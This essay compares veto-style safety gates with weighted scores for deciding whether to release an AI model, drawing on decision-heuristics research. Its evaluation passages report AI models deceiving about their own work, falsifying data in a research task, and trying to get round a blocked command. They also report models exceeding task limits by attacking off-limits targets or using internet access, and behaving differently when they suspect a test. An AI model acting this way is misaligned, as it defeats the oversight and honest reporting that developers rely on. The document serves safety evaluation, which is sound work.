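# Safety gates or weighted scores: should one failed check stop the release of an AI model?

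## Release decisions, safety checks and the two ways to combine them

Companies that develop large AI models run many safety checks before releasing a new one. The checks cover different dangers, and their results rarely all agree. For example, a model may refuse every request for help with a weapon but still mislead users about the work it has done. To decide whether to release the model, the company can treat each check as a gate, so that a single failure is enough to stop the release, or it can combine the results into a weighted score, in which good results make up for bad ones. OpenAI faced such a decision in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's deception and readiness to go beyond its task, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

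### What the developer decides

The release decision is the choice to release a model, hold it back, or release it with limits or added safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) mentions gradual release and hosted access, where users reach the model only through the developer's own service, as ways to limit a release. A developer that finds the risk too high can also add safeguards and assess the risk again, and it can recall a model already on the market.

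*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards, and the people who approve a release are supposed to judge it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's procedure, in which a leadership team reads an assessment of the residual risk, then asks for more testing, requires more mitigations or approves the model. The procedure does not list refusing release as an option, although the developer promises to stop development if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and the developer cannot mitigate the risk.

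OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the cancelled model, in stages, after delaying parts of its development and release to strengthen the protections around it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that only a group of testers would at first get the model's most advanced hacking abilities. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the rest of the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside programmers were due to follow within days.

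So a failed check does not have to end in cancellation. Comparing rules, though, only requires asking whether the developer approves or stops the proposed form of release.

### What results it has in hand

Safety checks produce roughly four kinds of results. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published at launch, has examples of each.

Dangerous-capability tests measure how much harm a model could do, or help someone else do, so a higher score is worse. Developers usually set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which their policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. In biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI tested Astra for this with four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. Astra scored above the company's mark on three of them, so OpenAI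 treated it as High. It reached the mark on none of the four tests for Critical. In cybersecurity, Astra did reach Critical, which means that it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. All such tests give a lower bound on a model's abilities, since better prompting or longer runs might bring out abilities that the testers missed.

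In a second group of tests, testers attack the model's safeguards. They try jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or file to make a model working for one person obey another. Gray Swan, a security company, tested Astra on 1,810 prompt injections. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the attacks succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier OpenAI model used for comparison throughout the card.

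Safety checks also cover how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm. In one of OpenAI's tests, a second model blocks a command as unsafe, and the testers watch whether the first model tries to get round the block. Sol tried in 5% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI also tested both models for deception. It gave them coding tasks that tempt a model to report work it has not done, and Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When the testers gave the models a task that called for a web search and took the search tool away, Sol failed to admit the problem ten times as often as Astra.

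The remaining kind is expert judgement, which includes judging the other three. OpenAI's specialists asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser without giving it any hints, and it produced a working attack after 29 hours. The specialists then found something no automatic score would have caught, which was that the copy Astra had attacked lacked some of the real product's protections. They had Astra adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Finally, an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

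The developer wants to know how much harm the model will do once people have it, and none of these results measures that directly. Psychologists who study decisions use the word *cue* for evidence used to infer something that can't be observed directly. A safety check is a cue to future harm, and it can be wrong: a model can pass and still do harm, or fail when it would have done little.

The Astra card reports many scores that need interpretation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects that some of the flaws were in its training data. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given and got in by recalling a different published one. On a 60-question test of hands-on biological knowledge, it scored 63% with refusals counted as failures and 90% with refusals counted as successes. OpenAI's threshold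 was 80%, so whether Astra scored above or below it depends on how refusals are counted.

The conduct tests are hard to interpret because a model may behave well when it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for scheming in AI models, found that Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the testers let it think. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

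Two checks on the same trait can also disagree. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises and placed a second, off-limits target nearby. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the off-limits target in 55% of cases, while Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a different simulation, in which internet access seems to have been left on by accident. In that simulation, Astra went beyond the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. The institute could not tell how much of Astra's behavior was due to Astra suspecting that it was in a simulation.

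A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore has results that differ in what they measure, how reliable they are and whether they support release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its short summary for the same launch, reports that Astra is better aligned and harder to jailbreak than Sol, but that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

### Gates and weighted scores

Suppose the developer converts the result of each check *i* to a score *s*ᵢ from 0 to 1, where 1 is the safest. This takes a good deal of work, because someone has to reverse the scoring of the capability tests, so that a more capable model scores lower, and decide how to express an expert's opinion as a number.

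A *weighted score* multiplies each result by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the products. The developer approves the model if the total reaches a cutoff *c*:

approve if *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ ≥ *c*

A *gate* is a check whose failure is enough to stop the release; another word for it is a veto. If every check is a gate with its own threshold *t*ᵢ, the developer has a *conjunctive rule*:

approve if *s*ᵢ ≥ *t*ᵢ for every check *i*

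*EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposal for how firms should evaluate generative AI, contains both formulas and refines the gate in two ways. The people responsible agree on the thresholds before they see any results, and they compare each threshold with the low end of the measurement's margin of error, so that a model cannot pass on a lucky run.

The weighted score is a *compensatory* rule because good results on some checks can offset a bad result on another. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) uses the weighted sum as its standard example of such a rule, where a big enough advantage on lesser cues can offset a large deficit on an important one and no cue is decisive alone. A gate is *non-compensatory* because good results on other checks cannot offset a failed one. Take-the-best, a rule from psychology, is also non-compensatory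 because it chooses between two options on a single cue and ignores the rest.

The two rules can lead to different decisions about the same model. In a hypothetical example, a model goes through five equally weighted checks, scoring 0.95 on four of them and 0.40 on the fifth, deception. The threshold is 0.80 for both the weighted total and each gate. The model's total is 0.84, so the weighted score would allow its release, but the deception gate would stop it.

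| Check | Score | Weight | Contribution to the total | Gate at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 | pass |
| Cyberattacks | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 | pass |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 | pass |
| Respect for restrictions | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 | pass |
| Deception | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | fail |
| Result | | | 0.84, approve | stop |

With a weighted score, a model can do very badly on one check and still pass. If the other four results stayed the same, the deception score could drop to 0.20 before the total fell to the cutoff. If the other four were perfect, the deception score could be zero and the total would still be 0.80. Gates, however, can stop a model with a higher total than one they let through. A second model that scores 0.81 on every check has a lower total than the first but passes all five gates, so a developer that uses gates releases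 the second and stops the first. A developer that ranks models by their totals prefers the first.

The type of average also matters. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) proposes a score based on a weighted geometric mean for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. This mean multiplies the results instead of adding them, so a low result reduces the score more than it would in an arithmetic mean. For the five checks, the score is (0.95⁴ × 0.40)^(1/5) ≈ 0.799, just under the cutoff, so the developer stops the model. But the rule is still compensatory, because raising the other four results from 0.95 to 0.96 lifts the score to 0.806, above the cutoff, while the deception result stays at 0.40.

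The same choice arises within single checks, where it is easy to overlook. In one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI lets an attacker try *n* times and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt, which makes every attempt a gate. For the coding tasks, it reports a rate of misrepresentation, in which honest answers offset dishonest ones. A figure such as 0.95 may therefore already include a good deal of compensation before it is combined with other scores.

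### Why each rule has some appeal

The intuition behind gates is that honesty in one area does not reduce a weapons risk. If a model helps someone with a pathogen, truthful reports about its coding do not make that help less dangerous. A weighted total implies an exchange rate between dangers. With the weights in the table, a 0.10 drop in safety on biological weapons lowers the total as much as a 0.10 drop on deception. It is hard to see what such a rate would be based on. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the risks of advanced AI include economic damage, physical harm, loss of trust and violations of rights, which may have no common measure.

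Risk managers outside AI do accept some trade-offs of this kind. Ziosi and colleagues cite the principle "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept a risk in one place if it has achieved an equal or larger reduction elsewhere. On this view, the total danger to the public is what matters. So a developer that stops a model over one moderate risk may leave people with an older model that is worse in every other respect.

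The better argument for weighing, to my mind's-eye version of a sceptical test engineer, would be about evidence.

Such an engineer knows how often a test goes wrong, and would say that one noisy result should not outweigh everything else known about a model. For example, OpenAI read the biology test with the 80% mark alongside three other tests. If OpenAI had made it a gate, the decision would have depended on how the company counted refusals. Similarly, a deception score of 0.40 might come from a deceptive model or from a faulty test, and a developer with four other tests of honesty would want to check those before deciding which.

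The two intuitions do not quite contradict each other, because "offset" means something different in each. A good result on one check cannot reduce the harm from another danger, but it can change what a developer should believe about that danger if both checks provide evidence about the same thing. Other honesty tests help a developer judge whether the honesty score of 0.40 is accurate. A test of biological knowledge provides little evidence about that, yet it has the same weight in the table's total.

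Established practice gives developers little guidance on how to combine safety checks. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' safety frameworks mostly accept or reject risks one at a time, with no overall judgement or only an implicit one. They also consider it unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. The same rule may not suit every check, because checks differ in how reliable they are, how much they overlap and how severe the harm they guard against would be. Developers therefore need to know which rule to use for which checks, and under which conditions.

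## How take-the-best works and how it differs from a veto

Research on take-the-best offers the most direct evidence on how well people decide when a single cue determines the choice. A veto also lets a single cue determine the choice, but it is a different rule, so results about one may not hold for the other.

*Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) proposed take-the-best as an account of how people make inferences with limited time and knowledge. Many decision theorists had dismissed such rules because they ignore most of the available information. Gigerenzer and Goldstein pointed out that hardly anyone had tested whether ignoring it does any harm.

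### The three steps

Take-the-best is for questions with two possible answers, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. A person who uses it goes through three steps:

1. Look up the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stop at the first cue that discriminates, which means that the two options differ on it.
3. Choose the option that this cue favours.

If no cue distinguishes the two options, the person guesses. The original version has an earlier step, in which a person who has heard of only one of the two cities chooses that one. This step doesn't apply to someone who knows both options, such as a developer comparing two of its own models.

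The *validity* of a cue is the share of right answers it gives among the pairs it tells apart:

*v* = *R* / (*R* + *W*)

Here *R* is the number of pairs in which the cue points to the right option, and *W* is the number in which it points to the wrong one. Pairs in which both options have the same value on the cue don't count. For example, a football team in the top league is a cue that a German city is large. In about 30% of pairs of large German cities, only one city has such a team, and that city is larger in 87% of those pairs, so the cue's validity is 0.87.

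The formula can mislead when there are few past cases. A cue that was right in its only case gets a validity of 1, the same as a cue that was right in all 150 of its cases. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, describes a Bayesian version that gives about 0.67 for the first cue and about 0.99 for the second. A developer ranking its safety checks by validity would probably face this problem, because it would need past models with both a test result and a known record of harm, and few exist.

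### Hamburg or Cologne?

Gigerenzer and Goldstein used nine cues to the size of a German city. The table lists them in order of validity, with the values for Hamburg and Cologne.

| Cue | Validity | Share of pairs it tells apart | Hamburg | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | 2% | no | no |
| Has been an exposition site | 0.91 | 25% | yes | yes |
| Football team in the top league | 0.87 | 30% | yes | yes |
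| On the Intercity rail line | 0.78 | 38% | yes | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | 30% | yes | no |
| One-letter code on licence plates | 0.75 | 34% | no | yes |
| University | 0.71 | 51% | yes | yes |
| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | 30% | no | no |
| In former East Germany | 0.51 | 27% | no | no |

The two cities have the same values on the first four cues. They differ on the fifth, because only Hamburg is a state capital. A person using take-the-best therefore chooses Hamburg without checking the later cues, including licence plates, which would favour Cologne. Hamburg is the right answer, since it had about 1.65 million inhabitants in the study's data and Cologne about 950,000. Someone who counted the cues in favour of each city would find five for each and have to guess.

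The rule can also go wrong. Nuremberg has been an exposition site and Bremen has not, so take-the-best picks Nuremberg as the larger city, although Bremen had about 57,000 more people.

Take-the-best chooses between two options using the most valid cue that discriminates between them, which can be a different cue for each pair. Gigerenzer and Goldstein call this the "best" cue. Each choice rests on one cue, but a person who makes many choices may use all nine. People often summarise the rule as using only the most valid cue overall, which is a large mistake in the case of the cities. The most valid cue there is whether a city is the national capital. It is always right but only helps when Berlin is one of the two cities, so a person who used that cue and guessed on all other pairs would be right about 51% of the time.

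A safety check can have the same limitation as the national-capital cue. If every recent model passes a check, it can't help a developer choose between them, however valid it is. The developer would then make most decisions using checks further down the list.

### How accurate the rule was

The study covered all 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, which form 3,403 pairs. Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people who recognised anywhere from none to all of the cities and knew between 0% and 100% of the facts about the ones they recognised. They simulated 500 people for each of 504 combinations of recognition and knowledge, and each simulated person judged every pair. To make the simulation realistic, the researchers asked 26 Chicago students which cities they had heard of. The cities the students recognised were larger than the ones they didn't in about 80% of comparisons,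 so the researchers gave the simulated people the same tendency.

Take-the-best was tested against five rules that use all the cues. Averaged over the different levels of knowledge, it gave the right answer for 65.8% of pairs. Adding up the favourable cues, each weighted by its validity, also scored 65.8%, multiple regression scored 65.7%, and a plain count of favourable cues scored 65.6%. Take-the-best looked up far fewer cue values, an average of 5.9 per pair out of a possible 20.

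Two of the competitors did worse, at about 62%. Both subtracted points for unfavourable cues, so they sometimes ranked a city that the simulated person had never heard of above a recognised one with many unfavourable cues. The gap disappeared when the researchers changed both rules to always choose the recognised city, so weighing itself did not cause it. The study is best read as a tie between take-the-best and good weighted rules.

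The order of the cues also mattered less than one might expect. A version that looked up the cues in random order still scored 64.7%.

These results do not mean that any of the rules was very accurate. Even in the best conditions, take-the-best was right only about 77% of the time. The study shows that a rule that ignores most of the evidence can do as well as rules that use all of it, but all of them could still be too unreliable for a high-stakes decision.

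Another limitation was that the researchers calculated the validities and regression weights from the same cities they used for the test, so the study measured how well each rule fits known data, which is easier than predicting new cases. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) reports a stricter test of whether any order of the cues is better than ordering them by validity. Researchers split the cities at random into a learning half and a testing half, and did this 100 times. In the learning half, the order by validity came close to the best of all 362,880 possible orders. In the testing half, it was more accurate than the order that had been best in the learning half, because that order partly fit chance patterns in the sample.

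Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) describe a similar result for whole rules. When the learning sample of cities is small, take-the-best nearly always compares the remaining cities more accurately than more elaborate methods. Researchers have since tested take-the-best on many other data sets, and the results depend on the environment.

### Comparing two models or judging one

Take-the-best compares two options, while a gate judges one option against a standard. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra compares the model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the kind of evidence that take-the-best uses. The report's High and Critical thresholds are the kind of standard that a gate uses, because they apply to a single model regardless of how the previous one scored.

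The deciding cue in take-the-best can also favour release. If a new model does better than the old one on the top check, the comparison ends and the developer releases the new model. Passing one gate is not enough for release, because the model must also pass all the others. So a developer that says "one check decides" could mean either that one bad result stops a release or that one good result secures it.

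Take-the-best also always picks one of its options. A developer that uses it to choose between two versions of a new model will release one of them, even if both are dangerous. The rule can lead to "release nothing" only if that is one of the options, and then someone has to decide how it scores. An unreleased model doesn't deceive customers or help anyone build a weapon, so on safety checks alone, releasing nothing would score at least as well as any release, and the developer would never have a reason to release anything. The comparison makes more sense if releasing nothing means that people keep using an older model.

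In a hypothetical case, a developer has ranked three checks by validity and set a minimum score of 0.80 on each. The developer has two candidates to replace its current model.

| Check, most valid first | Current model | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for restrictions | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Deception | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
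| Take-the-best, against the current model | | release A | keep the current model |
| Three gates at 0.80 | | stop | release B |

Candidate A beats the current model on the first check, so take-the-best favours releasing it, and the developer never looks at its deception score. That score is half the minimum, so a gate would stop the release. Candidate B passes every gate and is much better than the current model on two checks, but take-the-best rejects it because it loses on the first check by 0.01.

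*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* explains that take-the-best uses only the sign of the difference on the deciding cue, not its size. Candidate B therefore loses even though it trails by only 0.01. A variant called Δ-inference (delta-inference) moves on to the next cue unless the difference is larger than a margin Δ. With a margin of 0.05, the developer would ignore the 0.01 difference and choose candidate B for its resistance to jailbreaks. The developer would still choose candidate A, because its lead of 0.07 on the first check exceeds the margin. A margin keeps trivial differences from deciding the choice, but it does not turn take-the-best into a gate.

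A margin may not help in general, either. Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022) report in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics* that a margin of zero gave the best overall accuracy across 39 real-world data sets. This is some reason to let small differences count, but a difference of 0.01 in a safety score should not decide a comparison if the score varies that much from one run to the next.

The result for candidate A depends on graded scores. Take-the-best originally used yes-or-no cues, and if the developer records only whether each model reaches 0.80, the current model and candidate A both pass the first two checks. Take-the-best then chooses the current model on the third check. In general, a candidate that fails any check will lose to a model that passes all of them. But if the current model had failed the first check, candidate A would win even with pass-or-fail results, and take-the-best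 would again not reach its deception score.

The rules also treat missing results differently. Under take-the-best, a cue discriminates if one option has a favourable value and the other has an unfavourable or unknown one. If neither has a favourable value, the person moves on to the next cue, as they would when comparing two models that nobody has tested for deception. With a gate, a missing result can be enough to stop the release. In *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), a proposal for controlling what AI agents may do, an agent may act only if it passes every applicable gate, and an unknown result blocks the action just as a failure does. People can leave out a gate as not applicable only if the policy records the gate's scope and the reason for leaving it out.

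### Ranking by validity and ranking by importance

Take-the-best is a *lexicographic* rule, which means it works like the order of words in a dictionary. The first letter decides where a word goes, and the second matters only for words that share the first. Lexicographic rules can rank their criteria in any way. Wang and colleagues note that researchers have mostly used them to explain preferences, where there may be no correct answer. Take-the-best is for inferences that can be right or wrong, so it ranks cues by how often they have been right.

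The distinction matters for safety checks because the most important check may not be the most valid one. Validity depends on how many answers are right or wrong, regardless of how much harm a wrong answer does. If a developer puts biological weapons first because they could kill the most people, it is using a lexicographic rule but not take-the-best, so it can't use the accuracy figures from the German cities to justify its order.

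A conjunctive rule needs a minimum for each check, and take-the-best doesn't help set those minimums. The checks don't need to be ranked, because each has the same power to stop the release.

### Fast-and-frugal trees

Psychologists have also studied simple rules for accepting or rejecting a single option, and these are closer to what a developer needs. One such rule, the *fast-and-frugal tree*, is a short sequence of yes-or-no questions, each of which can end the decision. Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer (2011), in *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees*, define it by its exits, the points where a person stops and decides. Every question has one exit except the last, which has two, so a tree with *m* questions has *m* + 1 exits.

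One example is START, a system that New York paramedics used on 11 September 2001 to sort the injured. A paramedic first asks whether the person can walk, and anyone who can has to wait. For everyone else, the paramedic checks whether they are breathing, how fast they are breathing, their circulation, and whether they can follow simple commands. A bad result on any of these checks means immediate treatment.

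If every early exit in a tree leads to "stop", the tree is a conjunctive rule. The developer goes through the checks in order and stops the release at the first one the model fails. Only a model that passes every check reaches the "release" exit at the end.

London magistrates seem to decide about bail in this way. Luan and colleagues describe Dhami's study of 342 hearings in two courts, where magistrates had up to 25 pieces of information. A tree with three questions predicted their decisions better than a linear model that used all 25. In one court, the questions were whether the prosecution had opposed bail or asked for conditions, whether a previous court had imposed conditions or custody, and whether the police had done so. A yes to any of them led to conditions or custody, and a defendant with three no answers was released unconditionally.

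When all the early exits lead to "stop", the order of the questions doesn't affect the verdict, because the developer releases the model only if it passes everything. The order does affect the cost of testing. Suppose an automatic test costs $10,000 and an exercise with human experts costs $200,000, and that each stops one model in five, independently of the other. If the developer runs the cheaper test first, it pays for the exercise only 80% of the time, and the average cost is $170,000 per model. With the exercise first, the average is $208,000. The developer saves this money only if it stops testing after a failure. It may prefer to finish all the checks, since a team repairing a model will want to know everything that is wrong with it.

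### Other patterns of exits

An early exit can also lead to "release". Three checks in a fixed order allow four patterns of exits, which differ in how often the developer makes each kind of mistake. A *miss* is an unsafe model that the developer releases, and a *false alarm* is a safe model that it stops. The figures in the table are for a hypothetical developer whose checks each independently fail 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones.

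| First two exits | The developer stops the model if | Misses, as a share of unsafe models | False alarms, as a share of safe models |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop, stop | any check fails | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| stop, release | the first check fails, or both of the others do | 7.2% | 10.9% |
| release, stop | the first check fails and so does at least one other | 23.2% | 1.9% |
| release, release | all three checks fail | 48.8% | 0.1% |

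The percentages depend on the assumptions, but the direction of change from row to row does not. Luan and colleagues proved that, with the same checks in the same order, each pattern in this sequence stops no more safe models and no more unsafe models than the one before it. False alarms therefore can't increase from one row to the next, and misses can't decrease.

They also proved a general result for longer trees. When two trees are compared, the one with the "stop" exit at the first question where their exits differ is at least as strict, whatever exits come later. For instance, a tree with one "stop" exit followed by three "release" exits is at least as strict as a tree with one "release" exit followed by three "stop" exits, even though the second tree has more "stop" exits. The second tree can stop only models that fail the first check, and the first tree stops all of those models.

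In these mixed trees, the order of the checks can change the decision. With the "stop, release" pattern, a developer can swap the last two checks without changing the result, but if a different check moves to the front, failing that check alone stops the release. In simulations, Luan and colleagues found that such trees generally became less accurate when a weaker check came first.

Green and Mehr designed a tree to help doctors decide which patients with severe chest pain should go to a coronary care unit. A patient with a certain change in the electrocardiogram goes there at once. A patient without that change goes to an ordinary bed if their main complaint is something other than chest pain. The remaining patients go to the unit if they have any one of five other warning signs. This is the mixed "stop, release" pattern, where sending a patient to the unit corresponds to "stop".

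Luan and colleagues compared this tree with the other three patterns on the data from 89 patients. The strictest pattern, which sends a patient to the unit on any warning sign, caught every patient who needed to be there. The mixed tree also caught all of them, but sent fewer of the other patients there. With so few patients, the result may not hold elsewhere, but it shows that a rule with more vetoes is not automatically safer.

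The best pattern depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Luan and colleagues gave each correct decision 10 points and varied the penalties for mistakes, averaging the results over 6,006 simulated sets of cues. When the penalty was 50 points for a miss and 10 for a false alarm, the strictest tree did best, with "stop, release" close behind. When both penalties were 10, the two mixed trees did best. When the penalty was 10 for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, the strictest tree scored far below the other three. A developer can therefore choose a pattern with only a rough idea of which mistake is worse and by how much.

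False alarms can do serious harm in some settings, such as military checkpoints, where soldiers who mistake a civilian for a suicide attacker may kill or wound that person. Wang and colleagues describe a three-question tree for soldiers in this position. Its designers used reports of 1,060 incidents in Afghanistan to estimate that it could have reduced the 204 civilian casualties by more than 60%.

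For an AI developer, a "release" exit is harder to justify than a "stop" exit, because it lets one good result end the inquiry before the other checks are read. This makes little sense when the checks cover different dangers, but it can be reasonable when they cover the same one. For example, if a model clearly lacks the knowledge to help with a pathogen, the developer may not need to test whether its safeguards would block such help. If the model has the knowledge, the safeguards have to pass. The developer could use a small tree like this for each danger and still let any one danger stop the release.

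## When a weighted score gives the same answer as a veto

A weighted score can make the same decisions as take-the-best or a set of gates if its weights or cutoff have the right values. So when a developer adds up its results, whether one failed check can stop a release depends on those values.

### Choosing between two options

For a weighted sum to copy take-the-best, the first cue that tells the two options apart has to count for more than all the later cues together. Weights with this property are *non-compensatory*: each is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones, as in 1/2, 1/4, 1/8. With the weights in descending order, the condition is

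*w*ᵢ > *w*ᵢ₊₁ + *w*ᵢ₊₂ + … + *w*ₙ for every cue *i* before the last

Gigerenzer and colleagues report that Martignon and Hoffrage proved that a weighted sum performs the same as take-the-best if each weight is larger than the sum of all later weights and both methods rank the cues in the same order. The result holds for cues with only two values, 0 and 1. Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, explains it by adding up the cues one at a time. Cues on which the options agree add the same amount to both totals. The first cue on which they differ puts one option ahead by that cue's weight. Even if every later cue favours the other option, the later weights add up to less than that lead, so the other option's total stays lower.

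The weights 4, 2 and 1 have the same proportions as 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and they are the place values of a three-digit binary number, so an option with the cue values 1, 0, 1 scores 5. Take-the-best compares cues the way people compare two numbers of the same length, by looking for the first digit that differs. For the nine cues to the size of German cities, the weights would run from 256 down to 1. Hamburg would score 244 and Cologne 236, because they differ on only two cues. Hamburg gets 16 points for being a state capital, and Cologne gets 8 for its licence plates.

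If a weight is smaller than the sum of the later ones, the two rules can disagree, though perhaps not often. Hogarth and Karelaia (2003), in *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies*, worked through every case with three yes-or-no cues. Three cues allow eight profiles, which form 28 pairs. In 19 of those pairs, one option is at least as good as the other on every cue, so any sensible rule chooses it. In eight of the remaining nine, take-the-best and the weighted sum still agree, as long as the three weights are different. They can disagree only in the ninth, where one option has just the top cue in its favour and the other has both lesser cues. With weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, take-the-best chooses the option with the top cue, and the sum chooses the other by 0.60 to 0.40.

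Someone who saw only which AI models a developer chose would therefore have trouble telling which rule the developer used. The two rules often agree even though non-compensatory weights are fairly rare in real data. Şimşek found them in an average of 17% of the models fitted to each data set.

The match is much weaker when the cues have more than two values, because the lead on the top cue can then be tiny. In the earlier example with two candidates to replace a current model, take-the-best released candidate A and rejected candidate B. A sum with the weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 reverses both decisions, with scores of 0.776 for B, 0.749 for the current model and 0.735 for A. B's deficit of 0.01 on the first check lowers its score by only 0.005, and its leads on the other two checks add more than that.

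Much steeper weights would restore the match. If the developer records scores in steps of 0.01, a lead of one step must outweigh the largest possible deficit on all later checks, so each weight must be more than 100 times the sum of the later weights. For three checks, the weights 10,201, 101 and 1 would work. *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* derives the general conditions for attributes with a limited number of levels. On a continuous scale, no weights are steep enough, because a lead on the first check can be so small that a later check outweighs it.

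### Accepting or rejecting one option

A gate judges a single option, and the condition for copying it is different. Zabolotnii derived it in *Trust Is Not a Score*. Suppose that several detectors each give a risk signal, which is 1 if the detector finds a problem and 0 if it doesn't. A set of gates refuses whenever any signal is 1. A weighted risk score adds up the weights of the signals that are 1 and refuses when the total reaches a cutoff τ (tau). The two rules make the same decision in every case exactly when

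0 < τ ≤ the smallest weight

The weighted score and the veto always agree if the cutoff is above zero and no higher than the smallest weight. If no detector fires, the total is zero and both rules accept. If at least one fires, the total is at least the smallest weight, so it reaches the cutoff and both rules refuse. But if the cutoff is higher than some detector's weight, a case in which only that detector fires passes the weighted score even though it fails the gates. This proof assumes that all the weights are positive and that each detector fires alone in at least one case.

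A score that adds up passes instead of failures can also give the same answer as a veto. If each check counts only as a pass or a fail and the weights sum to 1, the developer has to require a total above 1 minus the smallest weight. With five equal weights, the total must be above 0.80, which only a model that passes all five checks can reach.

A weighted score can reproduce the gates even if its weights are compensatory. Weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 are compensatory because the largest is less than the other two together, but if a developer adds up the weights of the failed checks and stops a model at 0.25, any single failure stops it. Conversely, non-compensatory weights don't guarantee a veto. If a developer counts 4, 2 and 1 points for failing three checks and stops a model at 5 points, a model can fail the most important check and still be released. When a developer accepts or rejects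 one model, the cutoff determines whether good results can offset a bad one, whereas in a choice between two options the weights determine this.

Non-compensatory weights with different cutoffs give the four fast-and-frugal trees from the previous section:

| Cutoff, with 4, 2 and 1 points for failures | The developer stops the model if | First two exits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any check fails | stop, stop |
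| 3 | the first check fails, or both of the others do | stop, release |
| 5 | the first check fails and so does at least one other | release, stop |
| 7 | all three checks fail | release, release |

*Transparent, simple and robust fast-and-frugal trees and their construction* (Martignon, Erickson and Viale, 2022) gives the general theorem behind this. If you list all possible patterns of yes-or-no answers in dictionary order, a fast-and-frugal tree splits the list at one point and puts each side in its own category. In the table, the points order the patterns from 0 to 7, and the cutoff is the split.

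A weighted score that works as a veto can stop working as one when the developer adds a check. Suppose a developer has five checks, each with a weight of 0.20, and blocks release when the weights of the failed checks add up to 0.20 or more. Any single failure then blocks release. If the developer adds a sixth check and keeps the weights equal and summing to 1, each weight falls to about 0.17, and it takes two failures to block release unless the developer also lowers the cutoff.

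Equal weights can also favour some dangers over others. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indexes such as country rankings, warns that a category with more indicators gets more weight. If a developer runs three tests of hacking ability and one of deception, and weights all four equally, hacking gets three times the weight of deception.

### A test on the actions of an AI agent

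Zabolotnii also compared the rules in an experiment with 174 synthetic cases. Each case concerned a single file change proposed by an AI coding agent, so the cases are not evidence about model releases. Three detectors checked each change for edits outside the permitted files, passwords and other secrets, and tampering with the code's tests. Half of the changes were harmless. Of the 87 faulty ones, 63 called for a block and 24 for review by a person.

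The score used weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a cutoff of 0.6, all taken from an example in a software vendor's documentation. With these settings, it admitted 56 of the 63 changes that should have been blocked, while the gates admitted none. No single weight reaches 0.6, so the score can block a change only if at least two detectors fire. That happened in seven of the 63 cases, all involving renamed test files. The score also admitted all 24 changes that needed review.

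The one advantage of the lenient settings was that the score refused none of the 87 harmless changes. The gates refused two because the secrets detector wrongly flagged ordinary encoded text as a password or key.

Zabolotnii then tried all six ways of assigning the three weights to the detectors, each with 19 cutoffs. Of these 114 settings, only the 30 with a cutoff of 0.25 or lower matched the gates in every case, including the two mistaken refusals, as the proof predicts. So the score did badly because of its example settings, not because it added up the signals. The 30 out of 114 depends on which settings the experiment included, so it is not an estimate of how often real scores work.

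In the first run, the gates let through seven of the 24 changes that needed review. Zabolotnii then improved the detectors, and the gates caught all 24. That second result deserves somewhat less weight because the test used the same cases that had exposed the gaps.

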